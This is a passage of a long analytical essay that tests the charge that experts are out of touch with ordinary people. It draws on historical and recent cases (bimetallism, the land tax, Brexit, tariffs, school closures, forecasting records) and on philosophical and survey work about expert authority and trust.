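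De Bromhead and O'Rourke conclude that the economists were "more mistaken in their policy prescriptions" than the Populists. In an interview on VoxTalks Economics, O'Rourke went further and said that the Populists had been "100% right" and the economists "100% wrong." He cited Milton Friedman, who was not left-wing. But Friedman's verdict in *The Crime of 1873* (1990) was narrower. He thought that dropping silver in 1873 had been a serious mistake, but stressed that this judgment did not extend to 1896. By the time Bryan ran, Friedman wrote, Bryan was "trying to close the barn door after the horse had been stolen."

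By 1896 an ounce of gold bought about 32 ounces of silver, and the silver in a dollar was worth only 53 cents. If the mint had paid the old rate, people would have brought it cheap silver and sent their gold abroad, and the country would probably have ended up on silver alone. Bemis guessed that prices would then rise by about 30 percent. They had fallen by 21 percent in the previous three years, so this would have put them slightly above their 1893 level. He called this a just restoration for most debtors, though hard on recent lenders, and he worried about a panic in the meantime. He ended his article without choosing a side.

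Even the case for keeping silver in 1873 has limits. In *The Crime of 1873*, Velde (2002) estimated what would have happened, using a different model from Friedman's of world demand for gold and silver. He also found that prices would have been steadier in the 1880s. But as more countries adopted gold, they would have drawn it out of the United States, leaving only silver money there by 1903, and American prices would have almost doubled in a decade. The old rate could have lasted until the First World War if India, Russia and Austria-Hungary had also stayed on silver.

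Others think the silver campaign itself did damage. Fulford, Rhodes and Schwartzman (2020), in *Presidential Politics and Monetary Policy*, describe how banks became more willing to take on debt right after Bryan's defeat, especially in states where gold was plentiful. Fulford and Schwartzman treated this pattern as a sign of confidence in the gold standard and looked for it, or its reverse, in other years. They estimate that doubts about gold account for 50 to 75 percent of the rise in business failures during the panic of 1893. This is evidence that the threat of leaving gold was harmful, but they don't claim that gold was the right policy. A country that had never dropped silver would not have faced that threat.

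The Populists were therefore right about what was hurting farmers, and their remedy would have worked better in 1873 than in 1896. Gold was a poor example for Lind to choose, and later events make it a worse one. Most economists still defended the gold standard in the early 1930s, when it forced governments to keep money tight during a slump and helped turn that slump into the Great Depression.

Scholars also disagree about whether these critics were populists at all. De Bromhead and O'Rourke agree with Jan-Werner Müller that the People's Party never claimed to be the whole people. They add that it campaigned for secret ballots and the direct election of senators, which Americans now take for granted. They admit that many members used anti-Semitic language and that many white southern members were racists, but argue that neither fault set the party apart from its rivals. The economic historian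 Barry Eichengreen calls the Populist revolt arguably the first populist movement of the modern era. If de Bromhead and O'Rourke are right, the case can't show how often populists in the strict sense were right and the experts wrong. It still tests Lind's question, which is about professors and the people who thought them out of touch.

Detachment could explain Taussig's remark about debtors. *Populists at the Polls* (2019), a study of county election returns, shows that Bryan did well where interest rates were high and crop prices had fallen, so his voters seem to have known about hardships that Taussig denied. Detachment explains much less about the split over silver itself, because Andrews and Walker lived much as Taussig did. The trustees were concerned about money, so their position reflected financial interest rather than ignorance.

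### Henry George and the tax on land

Henry George left school as a boy, went to sea and worked as a printer before he wrote *Progress and Poverty* (1879), a bestseller about why poverty persisted in cities that were growing rich. He argued that landowners took much of the gain without doing anything to produce it. A vacant lot becomes valuable because other people build shops and railways around it. George wanted the government to take nearly all the rent of land, but not of the buildings on it, and to abolish every other tax.

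Most academic economists rejected this. The Gardner Museum's *Francis Amasa Walker* recounts Walker's prominent debate with George on land, rent and taxes. In one book, Walker refused even to discuss a project "so steeped in infamy." He and others thought it was theft to take the value of land from people who had bought it honestly.

Economists today think much better of half of the idea. A tax on wages may lead people to work less, and a tax on buildings may lead them to build less, but no tax can reduce the amount of land. Suppose a plot earns its owner $10,000 a year and buyers expect a 5 percent return, so it sells for $200,000. If the government takes $8,000 of the rent, the owner can't recover it by raising the rent, because he was already charging what tenants would pay and the plot is no more useful to them than before. The plot still goes to whoever can use it best, and only its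 price falls, to $40,000. Milton Friedman called a tax on the unimproved value of land the least bad tax, and the Mirrlees Review, a British study of the tax system led by a Nobel laureate, called the economic case for one "simple, and almost undeniable."

The same example illustrates Walker's worry. Someone who bought the plot for $200,000 the day before the announcement loses $160,000, while the seller loses nothing. Economists who favour the tax usually suggest phasing it in or applying it only to future increases in value.

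George's claim that a land tax could be the single tax is harder to defend. William Larson of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that the land of the 48 contiguous states was worth about $23 trillion in 2009. At a 5 percent return, it would have yielded $1.15 trillion in rent. A tax that took all of that rent would have covered less than a quarter of the more than $5 trillion that federal, state and local governments spent that year. Governments were much smaller in George's day, so he may have been less wrong about his own time.

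Lind is therefore right about the single tax as a complete system, but wrong if he means that taxing land was a crank's idea. It also wasn't the farmers' idea. The People's Party wanted an income tax with higher rates on higher incomes, and much of George's support came from cities.

Detachment is a weak explanation for the economists' hostility. They already knew from David Ricardo, who wrote sixty years earlier, that a tax on pure rent falls on the landlord, and their main objection was a moral one about property. George's years among poor workers may have helped him by leading him to ask why wages stayed low in rich cities.

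### Brexit

When Gove complained about experts, they were making two kinds of forecast about leaving the European Union, one of which covered the next two years. In May 2016 the British Treasury predicted that a vote to leave would cause an immediate recession, leave the economy 3.6 percent smaller after two years than it would otherwise have been, and put about 500,000 more people out of work. In a worse scenario, the economy would be 6 percent smaller.

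The pound fell sharply, as the Treasury had said it would, but there was no recession. Unemployment fell from about 5 percent at the time of the Brexit vote to about 4 percent two years later. The Treasury had assumed that the government would begin the process of leaving at once and that the Bank of England would do nothing to support the economy, but the government waited nine months and the Bank cut interest rates within weeks. Still, most households went on spending, which few forecasters had expected.

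The other forecasts covered the next ten or fifteen years. Most economists expected new barriers to trade with Britain's nearest neighbours to leave the country several percent poorer than if it had stayed. A small group of economists who supported leaving, led by Patrick Minford, predicted a gain of about 4 percent if Britain then removed its own tariffs.

*The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), by Nicholas Bloom of Stanford and four co-authors, compares Britain with similar countries, and British firms that depended heavily on the EU with firms that did not. It estimates that by 2025 Brexit had made the British economy 6 to 8 percent smaller than it would have been and cut business investment by 12 to 18 percent. It also finds that economists' forecasts from around the time of the referendum were accurate over five years but too optimistic over ten.

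The estimate is open to challenge because it depends on which countries are chosen to stand in for a Britain that stayed in the EU, and the pandemic and a jump in gas prices hit those countries to different degrees. Economists who backed leaving have objected that earlier comparisons of this type gave weight to the fast-growing United States. The comparison between firms helps with this because all of them were in Britain, and it also found a loss. The size of the loss is uncertain, but Minford's predicted gain now looks very unlikely.

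Both sides could feel that events had proved them right, because people can't see the loss in everyday life. Suppose an economy would have grown from 100 to 120 over ten years, but grew to 112 instead. It would be almost 7 percent smaller than it could have been, yet people would still see growth. A voter who heard warnings of disaster and then saw ordinary growth had reason to distrust the forecasters, but she would have been wrong to conclude that leaving had cost nothing.

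Economists' detachment might help explain the short-run error. Most were dismayed by the referendum result and may have assumed that households would be too, although about half the voters had just got what they wanted. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a simpler explanation is that economists are generally bad at predicting recessions. The long-run forecasts drew on decades of data about trade between neighbouring countries, so knowing more leave voters would not have improved them.

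### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Donald Trump announced tariffs on almost every country and promised that "jobs and factories will come roaring back." He and his advisers said that foreigners would pay. Most economists said that Americans would pay through higher prices and that factories that use imported steel and parts would suffer. Some added that a recession was likely, and the bank JPMorgan put the chance of one at 60 percent.

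The early evidence on who pays for tariffs strongly favoured the economists. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported in February 2026 that the average US tariff had risen from 2.6 percent to 13 percent over the previous year, and that Americans had paid nearly 90 percent of the cost. On a $100 shipment with a $10 tariff, foreign sellers had cut their prices by only about a dollar, so American importers and their customers paid the other nine.

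Economists overestimated how fast tariffs would raise consumer prices. In April 2025 the Yale Budget Lab calculated that the tariffs announced by then would raise the average tariff by about 20 percentage points and consumer prices by 2.3 percent. Using the daily prices of large retailers, Alberto Cavallo of Harvard and two colleagues estimated that tariffs had raised consumer prices by about 0.7 percent by the autumn. Much of the gap arose because the government postponed or reduced many tariffs. But the average tariff had still risen by about ten points, half of what the Lab had assumed, so a proportional forecast would have been about 1.2 percent, still above Cavallo's estimate. Firms had stocked up before the tariffs began, and many accepted lower profits for a while.

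The recession didn't come in 2025 either, and the factory jobs didn't come back. American manufacturers employed fewer people at the end of the year than at the start, but factory employment had been falling since 2023, so the drop doesn't show what the tariffs did. The best evidence on jobs comes from Trump's first term. David Autor and colleagues found that the 2018 and 2019 tariffs had no clear effect on employment in the industries they protected, while other countries' retaliation reduced employment, especially in farming.

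The policy changed again in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law used to impose many of the tariffs did not authorise them. The administration replaced them with a temporary tariff under a different law. Studies covering a year or so can't show whether tariffs will lead companies to build factories over ten years, and firms that expect the rules to change have less reason to build any.

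Critics of economists have a better case on an earlier question, trade with poorer countries. From the 1990s most economists supported freer trade with these countries and expected workers who lost their jobs to find others. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson later showed that in the American towns most exposed to Chinese imports, wages and employment stayed low for a decade or more. Detachment is a plausible part of the explanation. Residents of a furniture town in North Carolina could see that laid-off workers were neither moving away nor finding similar work, while an economist who had moved three times for work could easily assume that others would do the same. But measuring how much of the decline was due to China required comparing hundreds of towns.

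De Bromhead and O'Rourke point out that less educated workers oppose trade mainly in rich countries. If people opposed trade because its benefits are counterintuitive, as Heath suggests, these workers should oppose it everywhere. In one survey, 45 percent of American and 12 percent of Chinese respondents thought that trade lowers wages. Standard trade theory predicts roughly this pattern, because trade between rich and poor countries tends to lower the pay of less skilled workers in the rich countries and raise it in the poor ones. Many of these workers may understand their own interests quite well.

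### Closed schools

In the spring of 2020 nearly every country closed its schools to slow the spread of Covid-19, and most of the public agreed. The argument over reopening intensified that summer, when Trump insisted that American schools must reopen. Many Democratic cities kept theirs closed, some for more than a year.

Thomas Kane, Dan Goldhaber and colleagues compared the test scores of 2.1 million American pupils. Those whose schools taught in person for nearly all of the 2020–21 school year lost the equivalent of seven to ten weeks of learning in mathematics. Pupils in high-poverty schools that taught remotely for most of the year lost about 22 weeks. In the Netherlands, which closed its schools for only eight weeks and had excellent internet access, learning losses were up to 60 percent larger among children of less educated parents.

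School closures probably reduced infections somewhat. Sweden kept schools open for children under 16 and taught older pupils online, so researchers could compare the two groups' teachers. Those who taught in classrooms were about twice as likely to test positive as those who taught online. Parents of pupils in open schools were 17 percent more likely to test positive than parents of pupils at home. Whether preventing these infections was worth several months of lost learning depends on how many infections led to deaths, and on how one weighs those deaths against the lost learning.

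In *In Covid's Wake* (2025), the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue that universities, journalists and health officials failed to have this debate. In pandemic plans written before 2020, experts had warned that the evidence for many restrictions was weak and that poor people would bear much of the burden. Macedo and Lee say that officials set these warnings aside and treated dissenters as immoral. They cite an email in which Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, called for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal of three professors who opposed lockdowns. They also find that, before vaccines arrived, death rates were no lower in states with stricter policies. Macedo and Lee stress that most of the people who made and defended the rules could work from home.

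Defenders of the restrictions reply that such comparisons between states are crude. The virus reached crowded New York before anyone knew how to treat it, and states imposed stricter rules partly because they had more cases. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues, writing in The Lancet in 2023, adjusted for differences such as age and poverty and found that states with more mandates had fewer infections, but they found a clear link with fewer deaths only for vaccination. Defenders also say that officials had to act in March 2020 on very little information, which is a better defence of the first closures than of those a year later.

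Parents disagreed among themselves about reopening schools, so the dispute was not simply between intellectuals and everyone else. In June 2020 the American Academy of Pediatrics urged that pupils start the coming school year in person. Emily Oster, an economist at Brown, collected data that autumn suggesting that open schools were fairly safe. In a national survey in July 2020, 62 percent of white parents but only 46 percent of black parents agreed that schools should reopen for all pupils. Black Americans were dying of Covid at higher rates, so many parents had strong reasons for caution. Political scientists who studied school districts found that local party politics and the strength of teachers' unions predicted closures better than infection rates did.

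Detachment probably mattered more in this test than in the other five. A professor with a quiet study and a fast connection could easily misjudge what remote school meant to a family with one phone. But closures lasted longest in places where the same political party and unions were powerful, and partisanship would have distorted judgment even among people who knew those families well. Macedo and Lee blame both detachment and partisanship.

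### What forecasters get right

A fairer test than any single controversy is to ask many questions, record the answers in advance and count how many were right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for about twenty years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They typically gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's growth rate rising, falling or staying about the same.

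The experts did little better than if they had given each outcome the same chance. Simple rules, such as predicting that recent trends would continue, were more accurate. About 15 percent of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called nearly certain did not. People who had read the sort of material found in a good newspaper predicted outcomes outside their specialism about as well as specialists did.

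These results partly support Gove's later claim that experts often predict poorly even in their own field. Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates who had read short summaries of the facts, and they did much worse than the experts. He left out easy questions, which experts and newspaper readers would all have answered correctly. He has complained that people use his work to dismiss expertise altogether.

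Tetlock found that the way experts thought affected the accuracy of their forecasts more than their political leanings, degrees or years of experience, which made little difference. People who explained everything by one big idea did worse than people who drew on many ideas and changed their minds often. The experts whom journalists called most often were less accurate than the others. Tetlock didn't ask how the experts had grown up or whom they knew. But if their credentials and careers barely mattered, it is not obvious that a year of warehouse work would have improved their forecasts.

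More recently, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023), a large group of researchers, tested social scientists on their own subjects. It invited teams to predict monthly changes over a year in matters such as Americans' life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. The teams received past data and registered their forecasts in advance. In the first round, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. On average, these were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as assuming that next month would look like this month, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

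The tie with the public is weaker evidence against the teams than it sounds, because individual errors cancel out in a combined forecast, and nobody found that a typical citizen matched a typical team. The period was also unusual, since it began in the first months of the pandemic. Still, the result counts against the view that studying society enables people to predict it. Teams did better if they had published on the subject, came from several disciplines and used simple models. Expertise in the specific subject therefore helped even though studying society in general did not, which fits a lack of good theories better than a lack of contact with ordinary people.

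### The cases together

| Dispute | Most intellectuals | Populist critics | Outcome so far | Does detachment explain the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, 1890s | Keep gold | Coin silver freely | Critics right about the harm, doubtful on the remedy by 1896 | Perhaps the denial of farmers' hardship |
| Single tax, 1880s | Reject it | Tax only land | Taxing land is sound, but can't replace all other taxes | Little; the objection was moral |
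| Brexit | Quick recession, then a lasting loss | Little harm, or a gain | No recession, but a large loss by 2025 | Possibly the short-run error |
| Tariffs, 2025–26 | Americans pay; no gain in jobs | Foreigners pay; factories return | Americans paid; no early gain in jobs; prices rose less than forecast | Not this error, but perhaps earlier ones about displaced workers |
| School closures | Divided, though many defended long closures | Reopen in autumn 2020 | Heavy learning losses, worst for poor pupils; some reduction in infections | Plausibly, along with partisanship |
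| Forecasting records | Claim special insight | Experts predict badly | Specialists barely beat chance and lose to simple rules | No sign of it, but nobody measured it |

Adding up the rows would not give a score for intellectuals, because the total would depend on the choice of cases, such as gold, which embarrasses economists, or tariffs, which embarrass populists. De Bromhead and O'Rourke wrote partly to persuade their colleagues to be humble, so they chose episodes that gave economists reason for humility.

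Famous disputes are also a biased sample. Suppose experts and the public disagree on 1,000 questions and the experts are right on 900. Suppose also that all 100 of the experts' mistakes become famous, because a humbled expert makes a good story, but only one in twenty of their successes does. People will then remember 145 disputes, and the experts will have been wrong in 100 of them. Judging by these cases, they would conclude that experts are wrong more than two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is one in ten. Schoolbooks can also make experts look right more often than they are, if they celebrate the scientists who defied popular error and leave out the farmers who were right about their sheep.

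## Being right, being trusted and having the right to decide

Even if experts were right in nine out of ten of their disagreements with the public, it would still be unclear whether citizens, who can't check most of what experts tell them, have good reason to trust them, and whether experts should make the decisions. People often argue as if answering one question about experts answered the others. A defender of experts says that economists were right about a tariff, so voters should have left the matter to them. A populist says that nobody elected the economists, so there is no need to believe them about prices.

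A doctor may be right that a new patient should stop smoking, even if the patient can't yet tell whether she is a quack. Once he has asked about her training and heard two other doctors agree, he has good reason to trust her. That still doesn't give her the right to search his house for cigarettes.

### "What makes you boss?"

The best-known argument for separating knowledge from power is in the philosopher David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007). Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know them better than others. But he denies that this knowledge gives anyone authority, which he defines as the moral power to require others to act. Similarly, a surgeon's skill doesn't entitle her to operate without her patient's consent. Estlund's reply to someone who claims power because he knows best is "You might be correct, but what makes you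 boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

Estlund's main example is religion. If knowing the truth were enough to give people the right to rule, the followers of the true religion, whichever it is, could rule everyone who sincerely doubts it. In a 2006 debate on Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted to give economists more say, Estlund pointed out that replacing Catholics with economists doesn't improve the argument.

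Estlund requires that a ruler's claim to power be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. These exclude the crazy and the vicious, since otherwise a Nazi could veto any government, but include many people who are mistaken. He doubts that any list of wise people could pass this test, because educated people may share some trait that distorts their judgment more than their education improves it. Caplan had already adjusted his research for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund answered that traits nobody has thought to check might also matter.

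On Estlund's account, citizens' doubts about being ruled by professors only have to be reasonable. Citizens could therefore refuse to let professors rule them because professors seem out of touch, even if nobody had shown that detachment makes professors less accurate. They would need better evidence than that to reject what professors say about wages.

Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a far more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us." Estlund agreed that majorities boss people too, and his defence of democracy doesn't rest on numbers. He thinks democratic laws bind people because democracy tends to make better decisions than chance and is the most accurate method that all qualified points of view could accept. Fairness alone isn't enough for him, since flipping a coin between two candidates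 would be perfectly fair but nobody would accept it.

He compares this with a jury trial. A verdict binds the jailer even when the jury got it wrong, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. A jailer who thinks a prisoner is innocent isn't allowed to open the cell. Similarly, an economist who loses a vote on a tariff can still believe and say that the tariff is a mistake, but has to pay it.

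### The case against letting everyone vote

Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends a moderate form of rule by the knowledgeable, accepts most of Estlund's premises. But in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) argues that he doesn't commit the expert/boss fallacy, because he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be.

Brennan also compares voters to juries. He imagines a jury that ignores the evidence, one that convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and one made up of Christians who convict a man for being Muslim. He says nobody should enforce their verdicts, even if the defendant is guilty. Voters also impose serious decisions on people who can't walk away, including children and the minority who voted carefully. He concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate, and suggests an exam, like a driving test, on basic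 social science and the candidates.

Brennan grants, for the sake of argument, that a voter exam would fail Estlund's test, because reasonable people will disagree about where to set the pass mark. But a minimum voting age has the same fault, since it excludes some well-informed seventeen-year-olds and admits some badly informed adults, and few people consider this a grave injustice. Brennan thinks an exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, but that letting everyone vote is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries.

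Estlund's question is harder to escape than Brennan suggests. If half the country fails the exam, the other half rules them, and those who fail can ask what makes the others boss. Brennan's answer is that they can study and try again. A test of basic social science also leaves out much of what makes a voter competent, such as knowing how a hospital ward copes when two cleaners are off sick, or what sheep eat.

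Brennan himself raises the practical worry that a ruling party could write the exam to keep its opponents' supporters from voting. He admits he doesn't know whether an exam would lead to better government, and proposes trying it first in one relatively honest American state, such as New Hampshire.

Brennan holds that nobody should enforce an incompetent decision merely because the people who made it are usually competent. This principle also applies to experts. The government scientists in Cumbria were good at their jobs, but that did not justify fencing in the sheep against the farmers' advice.

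Democracies already give experts a good deal of power without an exam. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy produces a kind of rule by the knowledgeable that avoids Estlund's objections, so nobody has to choose between democracy and rule by the knowledgeable. Many parliaments have also handed decisions on interest rates to independent central banks. A central banker who is asked what makes her boss can answer that elected representatives gave her the job and can change the law that created it.

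### Accepting the facts and rejecting the verdict

A populist can believe everything economists say about the effects of a policy and still oppose it, since a policy position also includes a judgment about what to do. Suppose a trade agreement will save a million households $60 a year each on clothes and cost 2,000 textile workers $20,000 a year each. The households gain $60 million a year and the workers lose $40 million, so economists correctly report a net gain of $20 million a year.

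Someone who counts every dollar equally will support the agreement. Someone who gives a dollar lost by a laid-off worker more than 1.5 times the weight of a dollar saved by a shopper will oppose it, because 1.5 times 40 is 60. The two agree on every figure, and an economics degree doesn't show whose weights are right.

Economists often answer that the winners could compensate the losers. If the government took $40 from each household and gave it to the workers, nobody would be worse off and each household would still be $20 ahead. But the workers benefit only if the government actually pays them. A voter who doubts that it will is predicting what politicians will do, and she may have as much evidence for her prediction as the economists have for theirs.

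Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022), in *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy*, point out that during the Covid-19 pandemic epidemiologists knew more than most people about how the virus spread, but not about how to weigh deaths and illness against children's welfare or civil liberties. When crowds gathered to demonstrate, epidemiologists saw a risk of mass infection, lawyers saw people exercising a basic right and some political scientists saw a valuable form of participation, and all of them could have been correct.

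Hazlett makes a related distinction between questions a person can sensibly think through alone, such as how to weigh security against freedom, and questions a person can't answer alone because they take a great deal of data and statistical skill, such as whether illegal immigration causes crime. Populists therefore have their strongest case when they dispute how values are weighed, but many also dispute facts. Someone who supports a tariff because he thinks foreigners will pay it is wrong about a fact, however he weighs his values.

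### Trust takes more than competence

A brilliant investor who earns a commission on everything he sells may be the wrong person to ask about a pension, because his client also needs to know that he will use his skill for her benefit and tell her the truth. According to *‘Follow the science’*, a study of trust in scientists during the pandemic, researchers usually group the qualities that make someone trustworthy into ability, benevolence and integrity. Some add openness, meaning a willingness to listen.

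Being out of touch with people mainly makes it harder to serve their interests. A skilled and kind doctor may prescribe pills to take with breakfast, lunch and dinner without asking whether her patient works nights. She doesn't know enough about his life to serve his interests. He has no reason to doubt what she says about the drug, but some reason to doubt that her plan will suit him.

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) asked about these qualities separately in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, for which they surveyed 71,922 people online between November 2022 and August 2023.

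| What people believe about scientists | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| They are qualified to do high-impact research | 78% |
| Most are honest | 57% |
| Most are concerned about people's well-being | 56% |
| They pay attention to others' views | 42% |

On a combined scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.62, and no country's average was low. This offers little support for the view that the public has turned against science. But far more people think scientists know their subject than think they listen, and this 36-point gap between the top and bottom rows matches the populist complaint fairly well. The low figures don't all reflect hostility, since only 15 percent said that scientists were *not* concerned about people's well-being, and 29 percent chose the middle of the scale.

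The survey's respondents also wanted scientists to give high priority to public health, energy and poverty. The gap between what they wanted and what they thought scientists were doing was largest on poverty. People who saw larger gaps on these goals tended to trust scientists less, though the survey can't show which attitude caused the other.

These are opinions about scientists, whom Lind mostly exempts, and not about columnists or think tanks. They don't show whether scientists actually ignore other people's views. The researchers also say the online survey probably reached too many educated people in some poorer countries.

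Trust also affects who should decide. *Authority and Expertise*, a philosophical paper on the right to rule, argues that obeying an expert makes sense only if people can identify the right expert and follow her directives more reliably than they can judge the matter themselves. If some citizens have good reason to rely on one economist and others on her rival, neither economist has authority over them all.

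### Populists who want experts

Populists do not seem to object to expertise as such. In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, a survey of nine European countries, Bertsou and Caramani (2020) found that citizens with populist attitudes strongly preferred experts to politicians for solving problems. About 12 percent of citizens had a technocratic profile, meaning that they wanted independent experts to govern. Both groups distrusted ordinary party politics, but they disagreed about whether an elite should rule. *The technocratic side of populist attitudes*, a study of Spain, reports that the largest group in its survey wanted both rule by the people and more experts in politics.

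These answers are easier to understand if we distinguish expertise from authority. Someone can want engineers to design bridges and voters to decide where to build them. But the answers don't show whether populists follow expert advice they dislike.

Peresman, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Populists Listen to Expertise?* with about 7,500 people in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic. They scored people's populism by combining measures of faith in ordinary people, hostility to elites, and a tendency to see politics as a fight between good and evil. The table compares the highest-scoring quarter of people with the lowest-scoring quarter.

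| | Most populist quarter | Least populist quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the national government | 8% | 47% |
| Trust scientists | 62% | 87% |
| Find it acceptable for people to ignore scientific experts | 18% | 14% |
| Find it acceptable for politicians to back policies that contradict experts | 8% | 12% |
| Find it acceptable for governments to let scientific experts determine policy | 30% | 32% |

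Populists trusted scientists much less than other people did, but had nearly the same opinions about the role experts should play. Fewer than a third of either group wanted to let experts determine policy.

In the experiment, each participant read four pieces of advice, on climate policy, immigration policy, treatment for a transgender child, and whether to give birth at home or in hospital. The researchers randomly varied which side the advice took and whether the argument for it was strong or weak. Strong arguments included reasons and references to research, while weak ones were something like "this is what is usually done." Some versions also mentioned support from a government body or independent experts. Participants then rated how likely they were to follow or support the advice on a five-point scale.

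People at the top of the populism scale would score about 0.44 points lower than people at the bottom. A strong argument raised acceptance by 0.22 points, with about the same effect on populists as on others. Support from independent experts added only 0.05 points, and support from a government body added nothing. The results varied by country, and in Britain populism made no significant difference on any of the four topics.

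Populists also judged the same advice to be more poorly reasoned and more politically biased. In a statistical analysis, their suspicion of bias accounted for nearly all of their lower acceptance. This analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers didn't vary how biased the advice seemed, and populists may have called it biased because they had already rejected it. Earlier disagreement doesn't fully explain the suspicion, though, since it remained after the researchers adjusted for people's prior opinions on each topic.

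The political scientist Eric Merkley reached a gloomier result in *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus* (2020). In American surveys, people with a stronger general distrust of intellectuals and experts, which Merkley calls anti-intellectualism, were more likely to reject scientists' positions on climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified food and fluoride in drinking water. When Merkley told some participants that experts agreed on these questions, those who distrusted experts most moved further from the experts' position. Populist rhetoric strengthened this effect, even when it didn't mention experts.

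The two experiments are compatible because they tested different things on differently defined groups. Merkley sorted people by distrust of experts, and Peresman and colleagues by populism, which often comes with such distrust but isn't the same. Merkley's participants learned only that experts agreed, which gives people who already think experts are biased little reason to change their minds. Even a suspicious reader can assess a strong argument. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same people, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, experts who want to persuade populists would have reason to spend less time reporting how many of them agree and more time explaining why.

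### Sceptics still defer to someone

In the interview that made him famous, Gove said he was asking the public to trust themselves rather than him. But as Hazlett argues, populists who reject expert opinion mostly defer to someone else, and on questions such as immigration and crime they have little choice. Some turn to partisan news sites, and others to academics speaking outside their field, such as the climate sceptic Willie Soon, who trained in aerospace engineering. Hazlett concludes that critics are wrong to accuse populists of thinking for themselves too much, since the disagreement is about whom to believe.

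This weakens the common defence that populist scepticism is healthier than taking things on authority, but it doesn't show that populists believe the wrong people. A dissident may be right when the established experts are wrong, as Andrews was about falling prices in the 1890s. But anyone who distrusts economists for being out of touch should ask whether the dissident is out of touch too. A highly paid television host may have less in common with most viewers than the professors he mocks do.

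Hazlett also thinks that the loss of trust comes more from anger and a sense of betrayal than from doubts about accuracy. If so, publishing the experts' excellent record may not win sceptics back. The experiment on advice only partly supports this view. Populists did suspect the motives behind the advice, but better reasons still swayed them.

### Using the charge well

Suppose health economists recommend closing a small town's maternity ward and sending women to a larger hospital an hour away. The town's snowplough driver says the economists are out of touch, and she is right, because none of them has used the mountain road in winter.

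She would be wrong to conclude that the small ward is as safe as the large one. The economists got their figures from hospital records. Suppose that 4 babies in 1,000 die at the small ward and 3 in 1,000 at the large hospital. The town has 300 births a year, so the move would save about one life every three years.

But she can tell from the economists' detachment where to look for a mistake. If snow closes the road for ten days a year, about 8 of the 300 births will fall on those days. Suppose that being cut off from a hospital raises a baby's risk of dying by 4 percentage points. Closing the ward would then cause about 0.33 deaths a year, slightly more than it would prevent. If the risk rises by only 1 point, closing the ward would cause about 0.08 deaths a year and would still be safer. She knows how often the road closes, but she needs doctors to tell her the risk.

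She can therefore tell the economists about the road and ask them to redo the calculation. If they check the road records and publish a new figure, she has more reason to trust their next report. If they tell her to leave it to the professionals, she has less reason to trust it, although their original figure might still be right. She should be equally demanding of a local radio host who says the ward is perfectly safe, and ask about his interests and past record, as Goldman suggests for any expert.

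The town may also decide to keep the ward even if closing it would save lives. Some parents would accept a small extra risk to avoid an hour's drive in labour, and the economists have no special right to overrule them. An elected health board may have the right to make the decision, but its vote won't make the ward safer. The snowplough driver's vote for the board also affects neighbours who would prefer the larger hospital, so she owes them the care that Brennan demands of voters, whether or not she has to pass an exam. If the doctors tell her that the extra risk on snowy days is 1 point, and she still wants to keep the ward, she should admit to herself and her neighbours that keeping it will probably lead to one more baby dying every four or five years.
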